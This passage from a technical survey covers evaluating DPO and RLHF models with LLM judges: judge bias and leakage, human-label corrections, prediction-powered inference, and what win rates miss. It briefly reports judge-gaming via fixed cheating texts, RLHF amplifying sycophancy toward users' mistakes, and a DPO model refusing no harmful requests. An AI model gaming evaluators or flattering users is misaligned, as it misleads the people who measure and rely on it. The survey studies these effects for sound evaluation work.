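| One trained on the other's output | 19.3–22.3% | 60–61% | 39–40% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 54% | 46% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% | 49% |
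| Same model, which only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 53% | 47% |

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it doesn't affect every pair of teachers. It grew with the share of teacher-written data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic patterns cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students had therefore picked up patterns that the judges favoured without recognising where they came from.

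As the contrast between supervised training and DPO shows, leakage can favour one method because models trained in different ways absorb different amounts of the teacher's style, and a judge related to the teacher raises their scores by different amounts. The same effect could separate two preference losses trained on identical pairs. With a loss that fits every label closely, the model learns the labelling model's quirks along with its sound judgements. With a loss that tolerates wrong labels, it may not learn some of those quirks. If the labelling model is also the judge, the first loss gains an advantage that more prompts won't remove. Tuning with the same judge adds to the problem, because the search then favours settings that fit the quirks.

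Li and colleagues didn't test this directly. In their supervised runs, the teachers wrote the answers, but in the DPO runs they only chose between answers, so DPO's lower score may come from the data rather than the loss. Their results show that a related judge can give an unequal advantage, but they don't establish how large that advantage is when comparing two preference losses.

Comparing results with those from an unrelated judge helps check for leakage. If the new method beats DPO on 56% of prompts with a related judge and 52% with an unrelated one, 4 points of its win rate depend on the choice of judge. On 805 prompts, if the two judges disagree about the winner on a quarter of them, the 95% interval for this difference is about ±3.5 points. A clear difference doesn't prove leakage, since the judges may differ in ability or score different qualities. Changing the training labels while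 keeping the judge fixed is a stronger test, but it requires retraining with both methods.

### What helps, and what only seems to

A newer or larger judge may not be better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases. On LLMBar, a test with misleadingly attractive wrong answers, the smallest Qwen judge was 46% accurate and the second smallest 62%. Further increases in size brought smaller gains, and no MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before. When the order of the answers was swapped, the smallest Qwen judge changed 32% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax judges changed 12–15%.

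Asking one judge several times adds little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If the errors of $K$ votes have a correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the Qwen judges ρ was about 0.95, so five votes were worth about 1.04. For MiniMax it was about 0.7, and five votes were worth about 1.3. Mixing model families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three strong judges reduced order conflicts by 2–7% compared with its best member.

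Debate between judges has produced conflicting results. In Yang, Hou and Yang's tests, it raised accuracy by up to 32 points, but mainly when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3 4B reached 89.7% after debating with GLM-5.1, which scores 90.0% alone, so it would have been simpler to use only GLM-5.1. Their program also recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't parse a judge's opening verdict, and didn't log how often this happened. In Feng and colleagues' tests, debate usually made verdicts less consistent. Having the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair worked better, reducing order conflicts by 16%.

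Soumik compared several remedies by how often the judge's verdicts matched people's on MT-Bench. A prompt that combined criteria and written reasoning, run with the answers in both orders, raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

Swapping the order of the responses alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73% to 62%, and Soumik advises against swapping on such tests. But this accuracy score counts a tie as an error, while a win rate counts it as half a win, so the result is not a reason to avoid swapping when computing a win rate.

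None of these remedies addresses deliberate manipulation. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a fixed text unrelated to the prompt could score 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The paper called for defences, but the five-step protocol that Norman and colleagues proposed in 2026 for validating judges includes no test for manipulation.

### Tests to run before trusting a judge

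About 200 pairs of answers from the two methods are enough to find large errors. A reversal rate of 20% measured on 200 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.5 percentage points.

1. Judge every pair in both orders, and repeat one order with caching turned off. Report the verdicts that the swap changes beyond those that repetition changes, and the share of wins for the first position.
2. Lengthen one answer in each pair without adding content, first the winner and then the loser, and count the changed verdicts in each direction.
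3. If the judge gives scores, reverse the scale so that 1 means excellent, convert the results back and compare them with a plain repeat. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Gemma 4 31B repeated 96% of its MT-Bench scores exactly but matched only 62% after the reversal.
4. List every model that wrote or labelled training data. If the judge is related to any of them, judge the comparison again with an unrelated model and report both results.
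5. Replace some answers with good answers to other prompts. The judge should reject nearly all of them. This catches careless judging but not deliberate manipulation, so someone should also read a sample of the winning answers.
6. Count the outputs that the program couldn't read as a verdict, and record how it handled them.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the judge's version, its prompt or the type of task changes.

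## Checking the judge against people and correcting the score

A judge can pass all of these tests and still disagree with people about which answer is better. To check for this, an evaluator can draw a random sample of the test comparisons, hide the models' names, shuffle the order of the answers and ask people the same question the judge was asked. The evaluator can then use people's labels to measure how often the judge agrees with them and to correct the win rate.

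### The human study in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues ran this check on their summaries of Reddit posts. People and GPT-4 compared DPO, the SFT model, and PPO at a sampling temperature of 1 with PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. PPO writes much worse summaries at temperature 1. GPT-4 judged with the two prompts mentioned earlier, a simple one and one that also asked for concision.

| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
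|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement of people and GPT-4, simple | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of people and GPT-4, concise | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | – | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human raters because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But agreement on single comparisons doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate. When given the simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on the DPO summaries slightly more often than when given the concise one, but its win rate was 11 points too low, compared with 4 points too low for the concise prompt.

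The gap between the judge's win rate and the human win rate depends on whether the judge's errors cancel. Assuming no ties, GPT-4 with the concise prompt wrongly rejected DPO's summary in about 18.5% of comparisons and wrongly preferred it in about 14.5%. With the simple prompt, the figures were about 20.5% and 9.5%. The simple prompt produced fewer errors in total, about 30% compared with 33%, but it understated DPO's win rate by about 11 points instead of 4 because fewer of its errors cancelled.

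Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of comparisons, the win rate it gives a model can be wrong by up to $1-a$ in either direction. With 90% agreement, one model's win rate could be 10 percentage points too high and another's 10 points too low, so the judge's ranking of the two is guaranteed to be correct only if their true win rates differ by more than 20 points.

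### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is also hard to compare across tests. People preferred the other summary to PPO's at temperature 1 in 83% of cases, so a judge that always rejected it, without reading anything, would have agreed with them 83% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is barely better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and people gave each verdict at their observed rates but independently. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4 with the concise prompt, the table implies a kappa of about 0.33 on DPO's summaries, 0.56 on the SFT model's and 0.40 on PPO's at temperature 1. The comparison with the highest raw agreement doesn't have the highest kappa.

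Lushtaku and colleagues measured kappa on harder material, 2,000 English comparisons between 20 strong models from Chatbot Arena. Kappa was 0.11 to 0.17 for their prompted judges, which included GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash and several open models, and 0.08 for a judge fine-tuned for the task. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on 58.5% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

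People didn't do much better than the judges. When Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 French and English comparisons themselves, their kappa with the original voters was 0.2. The best judge in their table scored slightly lower, although they write that the judges outperform this figure. With 200 comparisons, the 95% interval around 0.2 is roughly ±0.14, so the data can't show whether the judges or the researchers agreed more with the voters.

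Agreement also has to be checked for each language. In the same project, even strong open judges were indistinguishable from random guessing in three languages, so JudgeArena excludes those languages by default.

### Why rankings can agree when verdicts don't

Benchmarks often report the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and people's, which makes the judge look much better than its agreement with people on individual prompts does. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a judge agrees with them on only 60% of prompts, with errors that fall at random. The judge picks A on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of prompts. Over 2,000 prompts, A would come out ahead about 96% of the time. Random errors shrink the gap between the two models without reversing it, so averaging over many prompts usually recovers the order.

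A judge's accuracy on individual votes and its accuracy in ranking models need to be measured separately, because errors that favour one model's style don't average out. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, which contains 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 models. On its hard prompts, a reward model named Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picked the answer people preferred only 56.6% of the time, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. A rule based only on the answers' verbosity picked the preferred answer more often, 59.8% of the time, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34.

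A rank correlation over 20 models is also imprecise. In Lushtaku and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest correlation, at 0.78 (interval 0.47 to 0.92). That interval includes the estimates for all the other judges, even the fine-tuned one at 0.48. In the Qwen3.5 family, kappa rose with model size from 0.12 to 0.15, while the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.69. The kappas are more useful for choosing a judge because they are precise to about ±0.03, although the kappa intervals for the three Qwen3.5 judges still overlap.

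The errors can also be large compared with the gap between models trained with different losses. When Lushtaku and colleagues replaced human votes with their default judge's verdicts, the models' Elo scores were off by 54 points on average, more than the 42-point gap that corresponds to a 56% win rate.

### Does an accurate judge train a better model?

The kind of model that judges answers often also labels the training pairs, so it matters whether its agreement with people predicts the result of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, tested this with nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked chosen and rejected answers from them to make a preference dataset. The researchers trained one model on each dataset with DPO and put the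 resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes.

A reward model's accuracy on single comparisons best predicted the score of the model trained with it, while its rank correlations had almost no relation to that score. The Skywork reward model with the excellent ranking produced a DPO model that scored 1,173, no better than the untrained Llama's 1,178. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, was 66.6% accurate on hard prompts and produced a model that scored 1,216. LMArena suggests, plausibly, that this is because DPO learns from individual pairs, so each wrong label does harm even if the errors would cancel in a ranking.

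The researchers got the strongest correlation between accuracy and the final score, 0.80, by emphasising each reward model's weakest categories. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.3 to 0.96. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive relation in a synthetic setting. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce models of quite different quality. Accuracy is therefore a sensible way to screen a labelling model, but it doesn't replace a training run.

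### Correcting a win rate with sensitivity and specificity

If people have labelled some comparisons, an evaluator can estimate how the judge's errors shift the win rate and undo the shift. The method comes from medicine, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to judges. It needs two rates:

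- Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer when people prefer it.
- Specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that the judge prefers the opponent's answer when people prefer that one.

Let $W_H$ be the win rate according to people and $W_J$ the win rate according to the judge. The judge awards a win either correctly or by mistake, so

$$W_J=q_1W_H+(1-q_0)(1-W_H)$$

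Solving for the human win rate gives the correction:

$$W_H=\frac{W_J+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge gives the tested model a 60% win rate, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected win rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%, so the 10 points above 50% came entirely from the judge's errors. A count confirms this. If people prefer each model on 50 of 100 prompts, the judge credits the tested model with 45 of its 50 real wins and 15 of its 50 real losses, for a total of 60.

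This judge overstates true win rates below 75% and understates those above. If two methods face the same opponent and the judge has the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ for both, it multiplies the difference between their win rates by $q_0+q_1-1$, here 0.6, so a true lead of 6 points appears as 3.6.

The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one, because the two rates are estimates too. With $n$ judged prompts, $m_1$ human labels that favour the tested model and $m_0$ that favour the opponent, its standard error is approximately

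$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{W_J(1-W_J)}{n}+\frac{(1-W_H)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{W_H^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

With 805 prompts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected win rate runs from 39% to 61%, or about ±11 points. The raw interval, 60% ± 3.4 points, seemed to show a clear lead. Narrowing the corrected interval much further would require more human labels, because even judging an unlimited number of prompts would leave it at ±9 points.

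In tests on Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues used a random tenth of the human votes to estimate the two rates and the rest to check the result. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the correction can make a ranking worse when labels are scarce. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates put all six models in the right order in 86% of the trials, and the corrected ones in only 46%. When 40% of the votes were used to estimate the two rates, the correction improved the ranking: the corrected win rates gave the right order in 75% of the trials, and the raw ones in 61%.

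The formula assumes that every verdict is a win or a loss. Lee and colleagues extend it to more categories, such as ties, by using a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label. A table with three categories has six rates to estimate instead of two, so it needs more human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labels that favour the tested model. If the 200 comparisons are a random sample and people are evenly split, the interval is ±6.9 points. That is narrower than the ±11 points from the correction, which also used 805 judged prompts. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval,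 where agreement is easier to reach.

The correction does so badly because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's two rates and ignores how many of them favour each model. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that information. It takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts and adds the average difference between people's scores and the judge's on the labelled ones:

$$\hat W_{\text{PPI}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}s^J_i}_{\text{judge's win rate}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(s^H_i-s^J_i\big)}_{\text{correction}}$$

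Here $s^J$ and $s^H$ are the judge's and people's scores for a comparison, $N$ is the number of unlabelled prompts, and $n$ is now the number of labelled ones. In the example, the judge gives 60% on the unlabelled prompts. On the labelled prompts, the judge gives 60% and people give 50%, so the estimate is 60% − (60% − 50%) = 50%. A tie can count as 0.5.

If the judge is poor, plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues explain that the remedy is a weighted average of the two estimates, where PPI's weight, λ, depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than human labels alone, apart from the error in estimating λ. The table compares the methods for the worked example, where 805 prompts have only the judge's scores and another 200 have human labels as well.

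| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±3.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±11 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Plain PPI | 50% | ±6.9 |
| PPI with the best weight (λ = 0.5) | 50% | ±5.8 |

### When each correction is biased

PPI requires the labelled comparisons to be a random sample of the ones being tested. Suppose they come instead from an older collection where people preferred the tested model 75% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same, its two kinds of error cancel there, so PPI leaves the judge's score of 60% unchanged. If people preferred the tested model only 25% of the time in the older collection, PPI subtracts 20 points and gives 40%. The sensitivity–specificity correction gives the right answer, 50%, in both cases, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend it.

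Correcting a win rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity assumes that both rates are the same on the labelled comparisons as on the tested ones. Using the same judge and prompt doesn't ensure this. The percentages published by Rafailov and colleagues imply that GPT-4 with the concise prompt had a sensitivity of about 0.63 and a specificity of 0.91 on the SFT model's summaries, but 0.68 and 0.65 on DPO's. If an evaluator had used the rates from the SFT summaries to correct DPO's win rate of 54%, the result would have been about 84%. PPI with the same labels would have given 65%. Human judges gave 58%, so the uncorrected figure was closer than either correction.

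The safest design is to have people label a random sample of the comparisons between the new method and the baseline, and to use weighted PPI. The sensitivity–specificity correction is mainly useful when the labels come from comparisons of the same kind but with a different share of wins. If the judge's error rates vary with answer length or prompt type, the evaluator can estimate them separately for each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate itself and lets them differ between groups.

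Labelling only the comparisons that the judge awarded to one side would distort both methods. For example, if people labelled only the comparisons the judge called wins, its sensitivity would look like 1. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe a better way to save labels when the aim is to measure agreement. They draw 20 random subsets, pick the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set, and have people label only that one. This reduced the number of labels needed by about a third. But the selected subset isn't a plain random sample, so it doesn't strictly meet PPI's requirement.

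### How many human labels a judge can replace

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can save. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and people's over single comparisons. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an unbiased estimate can be at most as precise as one from

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times as many human labels. Weighted PPI reaches this limit. In the worked example $r^2$ is 0.375, so 200 labels plus the judge are worth at most 320 labels alone. For GPT-4 on DPO's summaries, the published figures imply an $r^2$ of about 0.11, which makes 200 labels worth 225. With a kappa of 0.17 and evenly split verdicts, $r^2$ is about 0.03, and 200 labels are worth 206.

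Their best-known result is that a judge no better than the tested model can at most double the effective number of human labels. This is because $r^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's own score. The proof assumes that the evaluator picks the labelled items at random, wants an unbiased estimate and doesn't model which prompts the judge gets wrong.

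That condition suits tests with right answers, where a model's score measures its ability. A win rate between two similar models is close to 50% regardless of their ability, and most judges agree with people more often than that, so the theorem doesn't apply to such a comparison. The general formula still does. At a true win rate of 50%, with equal sensitivity and specificity, a judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of comparisons to more than double the effective number of human labels. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's verdicts did not double it for any of the six models.

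A judge that is weaker than the tested models can also reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although their true accuracies are 85% and 90%. PPI can correct this with more human labels, but adding only more verdicts from the judge increases the statistical certainty of the wrong order.

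The limit of two rises to four if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the tested model. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, a strong judge can spot the arithmetic errors of an 8-billion-parameter model. That advantage helps less where people's preferences are a matter of taste. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts further reduced the number of labels needed, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two when the tested model was stronger than the judge. Labelling a fixed number of items from each of several groups also rarely achieved a reduction of more than a factor of two.

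### When people disagree with each other

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Two people who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's agreed only 65% of the time, so the evaluator has to decide what a label represents.

A common mistake is to treat agreement between people as the most a judge can achieve. If people split 77% to 23% between two summaries on every prompt, two random people agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 77% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on 30% of prompts and evenly split on the rest, two random people still agree 65% of the time, but no judge can do better than 65%. So GPT-4's 67% could be close to the maximum or 10 points below it. Finding out which requires several labels on each comparison.

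Reporting the agreement between people separately helps show whether a judge's low agreement with them is due to the judge. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a very small GPT-2 model. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is unusually high. The average human score had a correlation of only 0.28 with the scores from Llama 3 8B and 0.34 with those from Qwen2.5 7B. Both judges are small and old, but the low correlations are clearly due to them rather than to disagreement between people.

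Having an expert settle disagreements makes sense for questions with a right answer, but for preferences it changes the quantity being measured. If 60% of people prefer the new method's answer on every prompt, the average vote gives it a win rate of 60%, but a majority vote on each prompt gives it 100%. A paper about user preferences should normally report the average vote, and PPI can use it directly by setting $s^H$ to the share of people who preferred the tested model.

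Votes on new prompts make the win rate more precise than repeated votes on old ones, as with a judge's verdicts. A reasonable compromise is to collect one vote per prompt on most of the sample and three or more per prompt on a random part of it, which is enough to estimate how much people disagree.

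## What a win rate leaves out

Human labels can correct a judge's win rate so that it matches how often people prefer a model's answers. But even an exact win rate doesn't show whether the preferred answers are more accurate, safer or more varied. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only measure that preference data alone can justify. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that judges' preferences are a poor measure of progress.

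### Why preference data lead to a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath ask what any score for a model must satisfy if the only information is which of two answers raters prefer. They set two conditions:

- Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt, a model that always gives the same answer and an opponent that always gives another. The score must be higher when raters are more likely to prefer the model's answer.
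- Prevalence-consistency requires the score to weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model answers like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The first condition fixes the score in the simplest case, and the second extends it to all other cases by averaging. The only scores that meet both conditions are averages of $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the model's answer and $h$ is any increasing function. Setting $h(P)=P$ gives the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs fails the second condition because the model may rarely write the stored answers.

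The theorem doesn't determine $h$, and the choice of $h$ can reverse a comparison. Suppose raters prefer one model's answer with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and another's with probability 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. The first model has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57.5%. If $h$ is the log odds, its average over prompts is the average difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model, and the second model leads by 0.78 to 0.41.

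DPO's loss is not a score of this kind, even when the model being trained generates new answers throughout training. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath with three possible answers, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.93. The table uses β = 1.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model |
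|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Model 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |

(Zhang and Ranganath print other values for the last two columns, in the same order. The ones here follow from their probabilities.)

Model 2 usually gives the best answer, which is what the win rate measures. Its loss is nevertheless higher than before training, because the loss measures how well the model's margins reproduce the raters' probabilities. Model 2 now gives B so rarely that its margin between A and B is 8.3, although the raters' preference corresponds to only 2.2. It has also shifted towards C over B, although raters slightly prefer B.

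### Better objectives, worse optimisation

If the win rate is the right measure, training could maximise it directly. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two public dialogue datasets. A separate model stood in for the true preferences, and it labelled the training pairs and judged the results. They trained with PPO and varied the function $h$, the value of β and whether training used the true preferences or one of two learned approximations.

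The 72 combinations had win rates between 34% and 70% against the starting model, and no choice was consistently best. On Anthropic's dialogues, RLHF with a learned reward model reached 55% to 70%, depending on β. Using the true preferences with the same objective produced worse models, with win rates of only 42% to 55%, even though the true preferences are better information than a learned reward model.

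A run's final training loss, which measures how well it optimised its own objective, predicted its win rate far better than any of these choices did. The p-value was 0.00008 for the loss and above 0.1 for each of the choices. But with 72 runs, the loss's p-value implies a rank correlation of only about 0.45, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The test for β is designed to detect a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a best value in the middle of the range.

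Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is better in theory than DPO, and DPO better than supervised training on the chosen answers, but that the reverse order holds for ease of optimisation. A proof that a new objective has a better optimum is therefore little evidence that training on it will produce a better model.

### A factual error costs less than a sarcastic tone

Feuer and colleagues note that papers claim gains in reasoning, accuracy or safety while mainly reporting judges' scores. To examine what those scores reflect, they used Arena-Hard and asked judges for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score across the tested models was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

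This doesn't prove that style determines the verdict. Correctness also correlates strongly with it, and each judge gave all its verdicts in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid this effect.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with DPO, and made one kind of change at a time to all of them. The researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to leave factual claims alone. The errors lowered the model's score by 13%, a bland style by 8%, extreme brevity by 63% and an obnoxious, sarcastic tone by 96%. These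 are relative reductions, so a win rate of 40% would drop to about 35% with an error in every answer, and to below 2% with the sarcastic tone.

The two changes aren't equally large, since one wrong fact in a long answer is easy to miss, while sarcasm affects every sentence. People might also reject sarcastic answers nearly every time, but Feuer and colleagues didn't test this. They used answers from one model and, to save money, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their result still shows that a model can get much less accurate while its win rate barely falls.

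Newer judges are good at finding errors when that is their only task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges that only had to classify answers as accurate or inaccurate were right an average of 96.5% of the time across 60 designs. But without a reference answer, judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026).

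Telling the judge to put accuracy first may not change the result. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gave GPT-4.1 this instruction for 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard. The tested model's score fell by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.95. The outcome changed on 27% of prompts, but about 20% change when the judge is rerun with the same instructions. The usual instructions may already favour the correct answer on such prompts, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy in ordinary chat.

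### Chat scores against tests with right answers

Feuer and colleagues also compared how several benchmarks rank eight leading models. The correlation between LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, was 0.94. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With eight models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the weak correlation is uncertain.

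SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style", is a more direct test that combines 19 existing benchmarks with a total of 152,380 questions. It reports separate scores for safety, instruction following and "world knowledge", which also includes mathematics, coding and reasoning. The safety tests supply 85% of the questions, while instruction following has only 740 prompts and a confidence interval of about ±3.5 points.

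They then trained three Llama 3 SFT models with DPO on UltraFeedback.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose by at least half in every row, while knowledge scores fell by 1 to 2 points. Feuer and colleagues write that judges' preferences don't correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. That claim is too strong for safety, because the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also had the largest gain in safety.

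Preference training doesn't always reduce knowledge either. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), DPO on five public datasets left a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score on the knowledge test MMLU within about half a point of where it started, and raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, by 2 to 7 points. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its preference stage raised the score on MMLU-Pro from 50.7 to 57.3 and on competition mathematics from 53 to 70. The effect depends on the data and the starting model, so each new method needs its own test.

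### The theorem doesn't say whose preferences count

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem applies whatever the raters prefer. If a judge always preferred the longer answer, the only valid score for that judge's preferences would be the share of prompts on which the model's answer was longer. The theorem shows how to summarise preferences, but not whether they are worth satisfying, so Feuer and colleagues' results are not a counterexample. Their choice of benchmarks also depends on a judgement about what matters, which preference data cannot provide.

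Preferences can reward traits that almost nobody would choose deliberately. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

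A small reward gap can have a large effect after training. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistake in the prompt in 30% of its answers, and every answer that agrees gets a reward exactly 1 higher than every answer that corrects the mistake. At β = 0.5, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. A judge that also favors agreement would count this as an improvement.

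Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimising for reward increases or decreases sycophancy by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, so optimising for preferences can also make a model more truthful.

Adding raters won't necessarily remove bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who label under the same conditions can share a bias, which measuring their agreement would not reveal. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a win rate and an unwanted bias can rise together if the model's better answers are also the biased ones.

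### What to run beside a win rate

An evaluator can test factual accuracy and mathematics with questions that have known answers, coding with problems whose solutions must pass tests, and instruction following with requests that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Including a benchmark that played no part in development also helps, because training can improve one test score at the expense of general quality. When Ettinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on tasks like those in IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mix of tasks avoided this.

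DPO can make a model refuse less often even when refusals are the chosen answers in its training pairs, so a test of refusals should use answers the model generates. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that a small Portuguese-language model reached nearly perfect accuracy on its DPO training pairs but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

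A win rate doesn't reward diversity. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a model that writes only answers with the top reward has the highest possible win rate, even if it always writes the same one. For problems with right answers, pass@K measures diversity indirectly. It is the share of problems that at least one of K sampled answers solves. A model that solves every problem half the time scores 50% at K = 1 and almost 100% at K = 32, while a model that always solves half the problems and never the rest scores 50% at any K. For open-ended prompts, the evaluator can sample several answers per prompt and count how many are substantially different.

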